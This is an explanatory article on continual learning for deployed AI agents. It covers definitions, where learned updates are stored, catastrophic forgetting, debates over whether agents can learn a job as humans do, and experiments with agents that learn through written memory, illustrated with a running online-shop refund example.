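# Continual learning of deployed AI agents in specialised domains: methods, evaluation and oversight

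## What it means for a deployed agent to keep learning

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving from experience throughout its working life. For an AI agent, this means that its own experience after release causes lasting changes in its behaviour. People routinely learn this way at work, but the way developers build most AI systems prevents them from doing so.

A language model is a neural network that produces text in response to input text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers in the network that are set during training. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as database queries and receiving the results before it takes the next step. An ordinary program around the model, called a harness, supplies its instructions, memory and tools.

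Developers train the model in large stages before release and then freeze the weights. Transformer's magazine article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praise or correction in a chat does not change the weights. Freezing them also protects the model. If every remark changed it, hostile users could train it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would gradually erode its original training. An agent whose weights stay fixed after release is a frozen agent, whether or not its harness keeps notes.

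Suppose an online shop uses a frozen agent that keeps no notes to answer its customers. The shop refunds goods returned within thirty days of delivery. On Monday the agent counts from the order date instead and refuses a refund to a customer who is still within the limit. A supervisor corrects it in the conversation. The agent issues the refund, and it counts correctly when the same customer asks about another parcel. On Tuesday a different customer writes with the same problem, and the agent refuses again.

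The agent received the supervisor's correction as text in Monday's input. Language models can use information in their current input without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Tuesday's conversation began with a new input and the same weights, so the correction was no longer available. Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes the same gap in research work, where someone who has written a paper with a model must supply that paper again before starting on the sequel. The correction was worth keeping, since *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that an agent with frozen weights and an external memory turned verdicts and after-the-fact corrections into lasting capability.

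A larger training run before release would probably not have helped the shop. Its refund rule is private, so it never appeared in the training data. Part of the rule is tacit, because experienced staff know when to waive the limit for a damaged parcel but have not written that down. The rule is also local, so a shared model trained on this shop's practice would be wrong for a shop that counts from the order date. And it changes every December, when the shop extends the window into January. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues more generally in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the most valuable information for a model, including what happens inside the organisations that use it and which mistakes it tends to make there, comes to light only in deployment. A firm can write its rules into the agent's instructions, and many corrections need nothing more. But it can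 only write down the rules it knows the agent lacks, and it often discovers that one is missing only after a customer has been wrongly refused a refund.

### The definition in symbols

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of professional assignments, gives a compact formula that covers every kind of update:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here n is the number of updates so far, θ is the weights, and s is whatever the agent retains outside them, such as memories and saved procedures. The experience e consists of traces (records of what the agent saw and did) and any feedback. U is the procedure that turns the current state and the experience into the next state. In the shop, e contains the wrongful refusal and the supervisor's correction. An agent with frozen weights can still learn under this formula, because s can change while θ stays the same. The shop's agent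 changes neither θ nor s, so it is the same on Tuesday as it was on Monday.

The same paper includes in its definition the aim that updates should improve later work and preserve useful earlier abilities. It is better to define learning without that aim, because an agent can also learn mistakes. A supervisor who misremembers the refund rule can teach the agent a wrong one, and that change will last just as long as a good one would. A firm therefore has to check both whether an agent learns and whether it learns the right things.

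### Where an update can be stored

An agent has several parts, and a lasting change can sit in any of them:

- **Weights:** further training changes the numbers inside the model, so that the agent counts from delivery without any reminder in its input.
- **Context:** the correction stays in the running text that the model reads, and has its effect for as long as the harness keeps that text.
- **Memory store:** the harness saves a record or lesson outside the weights and puts it back into the input when it seems relevant.
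- **Harness:** a person or the agent rewrites the standing instructions or the order of steps, for instance so that every refund case starts with a check of the delivery date.
- **Tools:** the agent gains a new tool or an altered one, such as a small calculator that returns the last day for a refund.

These categories overlap. A skill file, which is a written procedure that an agent or a person saves for reuse, could belong to the memory store or the harness, and *Continual Learning Exam* counts both memories and skills as harness state. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses different categories, including a separate one for the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads. A program can save these activations and reload them later. They are fast to use, but people can hardly read or edit them, and they work only with the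 model that produced them.

Where an agent stores what it learns matters because each place has different drawbacks. Text in the context takes effect immediately, but it lasts only for the session, and models use very long inputs less well. Entries in a memory store outlive the session, and a person can inspect, correct or delete individual entries. Lessons stored in the weights need no retrieval step and may carry over to different kinds of cases. However, updating the weights takes a lot of compute, and the lessons are hard to find or remove once training has spread them across the network. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that repeated weight updates can also turn passing feedback, or the agent's own errors, into lasting behaviour.

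### What continual learning is not

An agent that looks up the returns policy in the company handbook is using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. This may improve the agent's answers, but nothing in the handbook came from the agent's experience. If a manager edits the page, the agent's behaviour changes because of the edit, not because the agent learned from its work. The same retrieval system can support continual learning once the collection includes lessons from the agent's own cases. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that the test of a memory is whether it improves later actions, so storing and finding records is not enough. An agent could retrieve Monday's transcript on Tuesday and still make the mistake of counting the return period from the order date.

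A long conversation differs in how long its effects last. The agent adapts during the conversation, as it did for the customer with the other parcel, but it loses that adaptation when an ordinary session ends.

In periodic retraining, the developer trains a new version of the model, usually on a mix of old and new data so that it keeps what it had already learned. The new version is often better, but the developer chooses the data, and unless that data includes what happened in the shop, the new model will still make the refund mistake.

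*Continual Learning Exam* clarifies some related terms that cause confusion because they describe how or when an update happens, but not whether it lasts. Online learning is any setting where predictions, feedback and updates alternate as data arrive. Test-time training adjusts a model's parameters, or an adaptive memory, on the input it is processing. It contributes to continual learning only if the adjustment persists in later interactions. Case-based reasoning retrieves an old case, adapts its solution, checks the outcome and stores the new case, so it is one way a frozen agent could learn.

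### Three hard cases

Suppose that after Monday's correction the agent writes "count the thirty days from delivery" in a notes file, which the harness loads at the start of every conversation. On Tuesday the agent gives the new customer the refund. This is continual learning if "the agent" means the model together with its harness, which is the natural reading because the shop deployed both. Deleting the file would erase the lesson, so the learning is fragile, but it still took place. If the harness never loaded the file, the agent's behaviour would stay the same and it would not have learned. It is less clear whether the agent has learned when the supervisor writes the line. The agent's experience prompted the change, but a person worked out the lesson, and a system that relies on this can learn only as fast as people can write.

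Whether a model that gets new weights every week is learning continually depends on where the training material comes from. Patel imagines an agent that works with someone for a week, receives a thumbs up or a thumbs down at the end, and on a thumbs up has the lessons of the session trained into its base model. This is continual learning, but it is slow, because an agent that got a refund wrong on Tuesday would keep making the same mistake until the update. Training the model each week on newly published books would not be continual learning, because the material would not come from the agent's work. In practice, a weekly update may well mix both kinds of material.

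The hardest case to classify is an agent with a very long context that the operator later erases. New employees are often said to take six months to become productive, and Patel describes, then argues against, the idea that those six months could perhaps fit into the model's input. Such an agent would handle thousands of customers in one unbroken session, and a correction would still guide it months later. If the operator then cleared the session, the agent would return to its state at release. It seems right to call this continual learning for as long as the session lasts, since the correction affects many later tasks. However, there is no sharp threshold between an agent that keeps a lesson for an afternoon, much as in an ordinary conversation, and one that keeps it for half a year, like a trained employee, before losing it when the session is cleared.

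### Where researchers disagree

Many researchers would not count keeping a notes file as continual learning. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* (2026) contrasts adaptation through prompts, retrieval, memory and tools with "genuine internal learning". Patel likewise defines continual learning as updating a model's weights from its experience in deployment. The article in *Transformer* compares a chat model that keeps notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead.

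Others use the term for what this camp excludes. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies a coding agent that revises written skills after feedback while its model stays frozen, and calls this a form of continual learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* holds that learning after release does not strictly require weight updates. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that better use of notes and long inputs will make a "prosaic" kind of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, without a theoretical breakthrough.

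A third position is that both kinds of learning count, but neither is enough alone. In *Position*, a paper that grew out of a seminar on continual learning, Dorovatas, Schwerin and 22 colleagues (2026) argue for combining a memory that takes in new experience quickly with a model that absorbs the useful part of it through infrequent weight updates. They argue that notes alone are inadequate because stores grow without limit or lose information when compressed, and a frozen model cannot adapt to a fundamental change in its work. Lampinen goes further and calls the boundary between the current input and the weights artificial, since natural intelligence has no such sharp division.

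*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) also offers a definition, based on the problem rather than the mechanism. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, and the paper calls a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. A good agent could learn all the shop's rules and then stop if they were fixed, but when the rules change every season, an agent that stops learning will eventually be wrong.

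This dispute is partly about words, but it is also about whether written lessons can ever carry the kind of skill that training puts into weights, which no definition can settle. The broad definition is more useful to a firm that runs an agent, because the firm needs to know whether today's agent will behave like the one it approved last month, and a changed note can alter a refund decision just as a changed weight can.

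### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers do not let an agent's weights change a little after every correction because training a neural network on new material can erase what it learned before. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts a 1989 experiment in which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add. They first trained it on 17 sums involving the number one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got all of them right, then on 17 sums involving the number two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within the first five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth.

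People also forget, but less abruptly. In an earlier study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, for example "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the old pairs faded fairly gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task close to this one, the old pairs again vanished abruptly. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another, and none of the variants he tried solved the problem. Researchers call this rapid loss catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

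This happens because a network stores everything it learns in one shared set of weights. French describes each possible setting of the weights as a point in a landscape. Training on the ones moves the network to a point where it gets those sums right. Training on the twos then moves it to a point where it gets the new sums right, and nothing in the procedure preserves the old answers. Sometimes even a small change in the weights is enough to wipe out the earlier learning. But the shared weights also let a network generalise to cases it has never seen, so storing each fact separately would sacrifice much of what makes the network useful.

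Early studies of catastrophic forgetting used a strict test that counted a pattern as forgotten if any part of the output was too far from the right answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and found that it was often very quick. Some of the knowledge had survived in a form the test could not detect. Later work showed that networks do not always recover so quickly from catastrophic forgetting.

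The phenomenon arises from a trade-off that any learning system faces between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to retain what was already learned. The shop's agent needs plasticity to learn the December extension and stability to keep handling exchanges correctly. An agent can fail by lacking either one. A frozen model is perfectly stable but learns nothing, while McCloskey and Cohen's network readily learned the twos but lost the ones. Some networks also lose plasticity after long training on earlier tasks, becoming worse at learning later ones.

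Sources disagree about how far the old finding applies to today's much larger models. Lampinen argues that scale and broad initial training have reduced forgetting substantially without ending it. His best evidence is that developers train language models in several very different stages, which could not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Transformer, however, reports some evidence that larger language models may forget more. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that new training still overwrites old behaviour, in proportion to how far the update moves the model, which is compatible with both views. Lampinen's argument shows that developers can limit forgetting when they choose the data and the order of training. An agent that learns from whatever its customers write lacks that control, although methods such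 as mixing in old examples or restricting which weights may change reduce the damage.

A memory store does not remove the trade-off either. A new note does not overwrite the weights, but the model's input has room for only some of the notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes "functional forgetting", in which an old entry still exists but ranks too low in the search for the agent to see it. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* describes the opposite danger, that a lesson from one family of programming tasks enters the input for another family where it does not belong. In the shop, the note about delivery dates could rank below thousands of newer ones, while the note about the December extension is still retrieved in March.

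## Arguments over whether agents can learn a job as humans do

NeoCognition, a start-up in Palo Alto, makes the most direct commercial claim that agents can learn a job as people do. Yu Su, a professor at Ohio State University, founded it with Xiang Deng and Yu Gu, and it announced 40 million dollars in seed funding in April 2026. In that announcement, NeoCognition (2026) promised agents that specialise by learning a "world model of work", an internal account of the structure, workflows and constraints of the place where they operate. Su said the approach "mirrors how humans gain expertise on the job" and would make extensive manual customisation unnecessary. Walden Catalyst Ventures, one of the two lead investors, describes agents "that learn like humans" in *NeoCognition Emerges from Stealth to Build Expert AI Agents*.

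### Su's argument

Su (2026) gives the reasoning behind the claim in a conference talk, *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise*. He starts by asking why agents solve difficult programming problems yet make silly mistakes in everyday digital work. He thinks coding is a special case because the task, the change history, the error messages and the tests all exist as text or symbols. A language model can start reasoning about them without first working out how to represent its surroundings.

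Most work lacks this advantage. Su divides it into millions of micro-worlds, each a profession or company with its own "local physics", meaning the rules and limits that determine what an action does there. Two companies may configure the same software differently. In the online shop from the previous section, pressing "approve" on a refund might send the money at once, while in another shop the same button might put the case in a manager's queue. Su also assumes that these micro-worlds are too varied, and change too fast, for one fixed model to contain them all. An agent must therefore learn the one it works in.

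That premise is plausible, but it shows only that local knowledge has to reach the agent after release, and a good handbook in the agent's input could also supply it. Su responds by distinguishing intelligence from expertise. Intelligence is the capacity to reason through unfamiliar problems from the information provided, while expertise is the ability to act reliably, efficiently and with judgement in a particular domain. An expert who opens a very long bug report quickly sees where the fault probably lies. An experienced assistant who schedules a meeting weighs authority and urgency as well as looking for an empty slot. Experts also know when a rule has an exception and when work is good enough to stop. Handbooks convey little of this. A system without expertise can compensate by searching, for example by making a hundred attempts in parallel, but that takes a lot of computation, and an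 expert would have tried only the few plausible approaches.

Su proposes continual learning as the bridge between the two. He defines it as "adaptive compression of experience into reusable structures for future behavior", where "adaptive" means that what the agent has already learned affects how it stores the next experience. He predicts that a model that grows more intelligent without this ability will become the "world's smartest novice". He also speculates about a threshold, "escape intelligence", beyond which a good learning method could keep raising expertise without changes to the underlying model. Nobody has shown that the threshold exists, and Su makes it conditional on finding such a method.

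Su's argument is weak where he treats intelligence and expertise as largely independent, because in his own diagram expertise rises with intelligence, at a rate that depends on the learning method. A more intelligent model may therefore close part of the gap by learning local rules faster, but Su does not establish how much of it.

Su also claims that current agents complete tasks as intended only about half the time. The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience* reports that the company has published no benchmark to support this figure, though the article finds it broadly consistent with evaluations of coding agents. Success rates vary so much between tasks that a figure means little without a list of tasks. The figure also doesn't explain why agents fail. Suppose the shop's agent gets 50 of 100 refund cases wrong. A single lesson could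 fix all 50 if they depend on the delivery-date rule, but knowing the shop better would fix few of them if they come from scattered slips, such as clicking the wrong button.

### What NeoCognition has published

NeoCognition has released very little that outsiders could use to check its claim. According to The Next Web, when it announced its funding it had about 15 employees and no public product, and had disclosed little about its technical approach beyond the phrase "world model". As of June 2026, its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, listed no public models or datasets. AI Engineer's company profile, *AI agents and specialized intelligence research*, last checked on 28 August, still describes sales to businesses as a plan. In his talk, Su himself lists three unsolved problems to which a company selling expert agents would need at least partial answers: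 how to measure expertise, how to make an agent both dependable and quick to change, and how to combine learning in the weights with learning outside them.

The closest published evidence comes from a university group that includes Su. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate desktop software by looking at the screen. The agent first explores a program freely and looks through sample documents. A task generator then uses recordings of that exploration to write practice tasks, and the agent attempts each one several times. An automatic judge compares the program's state before and after each attempt, checks every requirement against screenshots, and passes or fails the attempt. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat the actions in successful attempts. After each round, the generator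 makes mastered tasks harder and breaks failed ones into smaller steps.

Across six programs, including office tools and an astronomy viewer, the agents' success rates rose by 3 to 29 percentage points on the programs they practised, without catastrophic forgetting on the others. No person wrote examples or graded the training attempts. The automated judge agreed with human graders 93% of the time, so the agents learned from some wrong verdicts, but evidently too few to prevent them from improving.

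The paper also supports Su's premise about micro-worlds. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, completed 37% of tasks on a general desktop benchmark but only 10% on a later one built around scientific software. That comparison is weak, because the scientific tasks may be harder. Software updates, a different operating system or a lower screen resolution reduced agents' success by up to 51% in relative terms. This is stronger evidence, because those changes affect the surroundings more than the job. The study is good evidence that an agent can specialise through practice. It does not settle whether agents specialise as people do, because the agent could reset its environment and retry the same task, which a new employee cannot do.

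### Five properties that can be checked

The phrase "as humans do" covers several abilities, and an agent could have some without the others.

People often learn a local rule from one or two cases. To test whether an agent can do the same, a firm could invent a rule, give the agent and a new employee the same corrected cases, and count how many each needs before handling new cases reliably. The rule has to be invented because an agent already trained on a real one would only appear to learn it quickly.

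An employee also learns more from a supervisor's remark than from a pass-or-fail verdict. Suppose a wrongly refused refund has eight equally likely explanations. Each verdict has only two possible values, so an agent needs at least three verdicts to find the right explanation (2³ = 8), even if it chooses its test cases perfectly. The single remark "count from delivery" is enough to identify it. If an agent uses such remarks, it should need fewer cases when a supervisor explains each correction than an identical copy that receives only verdicts.

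Knowing when a lesson applies is part of what Su calls conditional knowledge. The natural test uses pairs of cases on either side of a rule's boundary, such as two parcels returned after 35 days, one during the shop's Christmas extension and the other in spring. An agent has overextended the lesson if it refunds both, and has not learned it if it refuses both. Overall accuracy can hide either fault because most refund cases are far from the boundary.

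Human lessons also build on one another. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen gives the example of a mathematician who, having learned hundreds of concepts, learns the next one faster and may use it to understand the earlier ones better. Researchers call this effect of one task on another "transfer". To check for it, the shop could teach one agent refunds and then exchanges, and teach a copy only exchanges. If the first agent needs fewer cases to learn exchanges, learning refunds helped. *Continual Learning Exam* traces the goal of achieving such transfer to work on lifelong learning in the 1990s.

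Gradual forgetting is the easiest property to measure, since a firm only has to repeat old test cases after each new lesson and see whether scores fall gradually or sharply. It is also the least useful target. The Transformer article's writer passed calculus twelve years ago and says she would fail a quiz today, but no shop wants an agent that slowly forgets how refunds work. Human forgetting is valuable because it is often adaptive, so a better test would be whether an agent stops applying the Christmas extension when it ends and remembers everything else.

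Xue and colleagues' desktop agents did unevenly on these tests. The agents retained their old abilities and moved on to harder tasks as they improved. But they learned from repeated attempts and were told only whether each one succeeded. The training method also gave every action in an attempt the same credit, so a useless click in a successful attempt counted as much as a useful one.

### Arguments that current models lack these abilities

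Patel has argued the sceptical case for longer than most. According to Transformer, he wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" that researchers would not solve within a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. A year on, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gave a more specific reason for his scepticism. AI companies are betting that training models on millions of tasks with checkable answers will give them general skill. Patel argues that a domain must have checkable answers and also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that resets exactly.

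Coding meets this condition, because a thousand agents can each work on their own copy of the same program. Buying something on Amazon does not, because the company would detect and block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. Developers can build replicas of such sites, and Patel accepts that AI systems may soon build them well enough to fix agents' problems with computer use. But many jobs can't be replicated this way. It may take months to find out whether a legal strategy or a business plan worked, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times, changing one decision each time, to see which mattered. An agent in such a job has to learn from a few ambiguous experiences, and Patel estimates that today's models learn about a millionth as much as humans do from each training example. He does not show how he reached that figure, so it is best read as meaning only that models learn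 far less efficiently than humans.

The desktop experiment fits his account well, since Xue and colleagues could create and delete copies of their programs in batches. It remains uncertain whether skills that a model acquires by practising a task many times carry over to jobs that can't be practised this way, which Patel calls an open empirical question. As evidence that they may not, he cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that a model trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because handling longer inputs and transferring skill to a new job are different problems.

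The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more technical argument against the idea that notes or long inputs could replace changes to the weights. He imagines giving several linear algebra textbooks as input to a model whose training data contained nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. It produces each piece of text by passing its whole input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices, and the model has too few layers to build up all these concepts on every pass. A human student can learn from the same books because her brain changes as she reads, so by the third week she can easily follow pages that meant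 nothing to her at first.

The obvious reply is that the model can write down what it has worked out. Each sentence it writes becomes input for the next pass, so it can reason through far more steps than it has layers, and further training might teach it to write explanations that are especially easy for it to absorb. Byrnes answers that such notes are just another textbook, which the model must still interpret with the same unchanged weights. Nobody has tested his prediction experimentally. Even if he is right, the result would matter most for jobs that require new concepts. A large share of what a new employee learns is probably like the shop's refund rule, which combines "thirty days" and "delivery", concepts that any language model already handles.

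Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they make a broader argument, the "big world hypothesis". It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation that it must keep updating. Sutton even objects to the term "continual learning", because he thinks all learning is continual and a system that learns only in a special phase is odd.

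The hypothesis resembles Su's premise about micro-worlds, but Su is content to start from existing language models, while Sutton thinks they amount to about a quarter of intelligence. The hypothesis gives a good reason for an agent to keep learning, but a weaker reason to do so by updating its weights. A shop whose rules change four times a year could update a written file instead. The hypothesis also doesn't establish how quickly an approximation becomes outdated, which might take years in a job that changes slowly.

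Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue that engineers currently do most of the learning for AI systems, according to *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, The Indian Express' summary of their March 2026 paper. When a deployed system meets conditions it cannot handle, human experts collect new data, design new training and rebuild the model. The paper distinguishes learning by observation (System A), which scales well but cannot separate cause from correlation, from learning by action (System B), which is grounded in real consequences but needs huge amounts of trial and error. Animals constantly switch between the two. The paper proposes adding a controller, System M, that would monitor signals such as surprise and uncertainty and decide what to attend to, when to explore and which way of learning to use.

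In the shop, the supervisor does this by noticing that the refusal was wrong and presenting the correction as something worth remembering. Without her, the agent would have to work out for itself that an unusual number of refused customers write back angrily and that the refund rule is the likely cause. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, set a similar standard in his comments to Transformer. He said that a system that learned at a human level would gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was facing.

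The controller remains a proposal. Its designers would develop it by simulating millions of learning lifetimes and keeping the versions that learned fastest, much as evolution shaped the learning instincts of animals. That would require fast simulators with realistic social dynamics, and Patel says nobody can build these for many jobs.

### Arguments that long contexts and shared lessons are enough

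Patel states the opposing case fairly before he rejects it. In that case, inefficient training matters less than it seems, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. The user is affected by how fast the model learns within a session, and that has been improving. On this view, an input long enough to hold a new employee's first six months would be enough for the model to learn the job.

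This is less far-fetched than it sounds. Transformer reports that several models accept one to two million tokens (the word fragments that models read), and equates two million tokens with about 25 novels. That is roughly one novel a week for six months. A person's emails and meeting notes from that period might well fit. The full record of an agent that handles hundreds of customers a day would not, so a person or system must still choose what to keep, which is again Su's problem of compression. Patel adds that people do not store experience word for word, and that compressing it helps them to generalise.

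Some researchers doubt that human-like learning is necessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from how humans learn, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models would transform the economy even without continual learning. Lampinen considers the problem important but concedes that human-like learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a model does, but the model may still find something new in it. This argument is strong for employers, because how an agent learned a job matters little if it does the job well enough with good instructions.

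Agents also have an advantage over people because a firm can give one agent's lesson to every copy at once. Suppose one case in a thousand involves a particular customs problem. A clerk who handles 20 cases a day sees it about once every 50 working days. Five hundred copies of an agent, each handling 20 cases a day, together see it ten times a day, and one useful note about it could reach them all by the evening. They can therefore learn less from each case than the clerk does and still be ahead of the clerk within a week. Su would go further and feed what specialised agents learn in many private micro-worlds back into a general model.

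Pooling helps only where the copies face the same problem many times. It does nothing for an agent advising on a single election, and little for one serving a small shop with its own rule. It also spreads errors, since a wrong note about customs duty would reach all five hundred copies as fast as a correct one. Shared experience substitutes for human efficiency in high-volume work, which is probably where many firms will use agents first. But it does not answer Patel's argument about jobs with few cases and slow results.

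### What the brain comparison supports

Several of these arguments rest on a theory that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by using two learning systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores a new memory quickly, in a pattern of neurons that overlaps little with those of other memories, so the new memory does not overwrite old ones. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, adjusts its connections slowly, more like an artificial network in training. Lampinen explains that the hippocampus can hold a new memory while the neocortex learns it gradually, mixed in with other experiences.

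Mixing old examples with new ones protects the old knowledge. The network described in the previous section, which learned the ones and then the twos, lost its earlier sums because the second round of training contained only new sums. If each round had included both, training would have at once detected and corrected any change that made the network get 1 + 3 wrong.

Engineers have made good use of this idea. Reinforcement learning programs often store past experiences and replay them among new ones, and Dorovatas and colleagues apply the same principle in their proposal to pair a fast memory with infrequent weight updates. Google's Nested Learning, which Transformer describes, gives a network some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. A model built this way outperformed standard designs on several benchmarks, but it was tiny by current standards, and the tests did not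 measure whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Liu thought it probably just forgets a little less.

The comparison with human learning is much weaker as evidence about what agents can do. Su uses human learning to prove that some physical system can be both adaptable and dependable, but this does not prove that a language model with a notes file can be. The parts of the brain and the agent do not match closely either. In the theory, the hippocampus helps to train the cortex, whereas an agent's notes leave its weights unchanged unless someone sets up further training. Lampinen also points out that the brain does not divide the work so neatly by speed. Connections between neurons can change over milliseconds or last a lifetime, and memory for events operates over anything from less than a minute to many years. NeoCognition's statement that its method mirrors human learning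 therefore explains where the idea came from, but gives no reason to expect the method to work.

Lampinen also thinks that the field spent too long on forgetting, the problem the two-system theory was meant to solve. Networks that seem to have forgotten a task often retain much of the relevant information in their earlier layers, and retraining only the output layers can recover it. Scale helps partly because adjustments for different tasks interfere less in wider networks. Ordinary techniques, such as penalising large weights, also reduce the loss of plasticity.

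Lampinen sees cumulative learning as the real gap. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they do not learn a new field as efficiently as that background should allow. Developers can save notes, retrieve old documents or train a model to behave as if a text were still in its input, but they have no general method for carrying what a model learns in one session into later work. Lampinen leaves open whether combining these methods would be enough once frequent updates become cheaper, or whether models need a design without what he calls the artificial boundary between input and weights.

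This diagnosis partly supports both sides. If forgetting is manageable, Patel's demand for learning in the weights is more practical than the older experiments suggest. But Lampinen finds building on earlier lessons the weakest of the five properties above, and an agent could pass every test for forgetting without being able to do this.

### Forecasts

In August 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer, which reported both remarks in January 2026, also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who thought the field was three to five big papers away. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was less confident. He remarks in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translated discussion from the same month,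 that people do not know how to do continual learning or whether it can be done.

Amodei gave no date, so his claim cannot yet be shown to be wrong, and Lampinen's account of forgetting is roughly what one would expect if Amodei were right. Douglas gave a date but did not say what would count as "satisfying". By the broad definition in *Continual Learning Exam*, which counts lasting changes to an agent's notes and instructions, agents can already learn after release, and his forecast might generously be judged correct if they learned well enough. If learning means that a released model keeps absorbing its own work into its weights, his forecast looks unmet as of October 2026. In June, Patel was still complaining that AI companies throw away what their models could learn in deployment. Su's talk treated the central problems as open, and Noeri, a newer rival to NeoCognition, describes today's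 models as frozen once training ends. Su and Noeri have a commercial interest in the problem being unsolved, so their testimony deserves slightly less weight. But the strongest result on the other side, from Xue and colleagues, covers only six desktop programs in a laboratory, which is far from showing that a product can learn whatever job its owner gives it.

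## Experiments with agents that learn through written memory

Xue and colleagues improved their desktop agents by changing the models' weights. Many firms can't or don't want to do this, but any firm can let an agent keep notes. The agents in this section all run on frozen models and learn only through a memory store, so the experiments test how much an agent can improve by keeping notes.

### The loop, step by step

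Most of these systems repeat one cycle. Suppose the shop's agent is handling a return on Monday 6 April. The customer ordered the parcel on 1 March and received it on 9 March.

The agent acts, and the harness saves a trace containing the customer's message, both dates, the agent's reasoning that 36 days have passed, and the refusal. The harness then attaches feedback to the trace. This feedback might be just a verdict ("wrong") or a correction ("the thirty days start at delivery, so this customer is on day 28").

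A language model, usually the one that runs the agent, then reads the trace and the feedback and writes a lesson. From the correction, it can write "When a customer asks for a refund, count thirty days from delivery, not from the order." From the verdict, it may be able to write only "Refusing this return because of the order date was a mistake", because the verdict doesn't include the right rule. The memory system in *Learning on the Job* enforces this difference by letting the agent record only what to avoid after a failure without a correction.

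The harness stores the lesson with a title, a link to the trace and a search key, which could be a question a future agent would ask, such as "Is this customer still within the return period?" Some systems check new lessons before relying on them in later tasks. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), the agent can use a new lesson immediately within the same task, but the lesson remains a candidate for later tasks until its predictions match what the agent observes. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a medical version. One component predicts a prescription from the patient's history, and another compares it with the physician's and proposes a lesson. A third decides what enters the memory, and each proposal keeps a record of the case behind it.

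On Tuesday another customer asks about a late return. The harness searches the store for entries whose keys resemble the new request, finds the lesson and adds it to the input. In some systems the agent has to decide to search, and if it doesn't, the lesson isn't used.

The last step is to revise or delete lessons. In January a supervisor approves the return of a parcel delivered 40 days earlier, in December, because of the Christmas extension. This seems to contradict the lesson, but deleting the lesson would bring back the old mistake. The entry needs a condition: "Count thirty days from delivery. For parcels delivered in December, accept returns until 31 January." However, a model that keeps rewriting its lessons can ruin them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports one test in which accuracy was 43.2% with continual rewriting and 76.6% with unedited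 traces.

### Traces, lessons and skill files

The harness can store long or short records. *Experience Compression Spectrum* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places memories, skills and rules on a single scale of increasing compression. A raw trace keeps everything, including much that the agent will never need again, while a distilled lesson is only a sentence or two. A skill file contains a whole procedure, such as the five steps of a refund with the checks to make at each one, and sometimes includes a program the agent can run.

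This work follows the approaches of three systems from 2023. In Reflexion, an agent wrote comments on its failed attempt before trying again. ExpeL drew reusable lessons from a training phase, and Voyager built up a library of executable skills in the game Minecraft.

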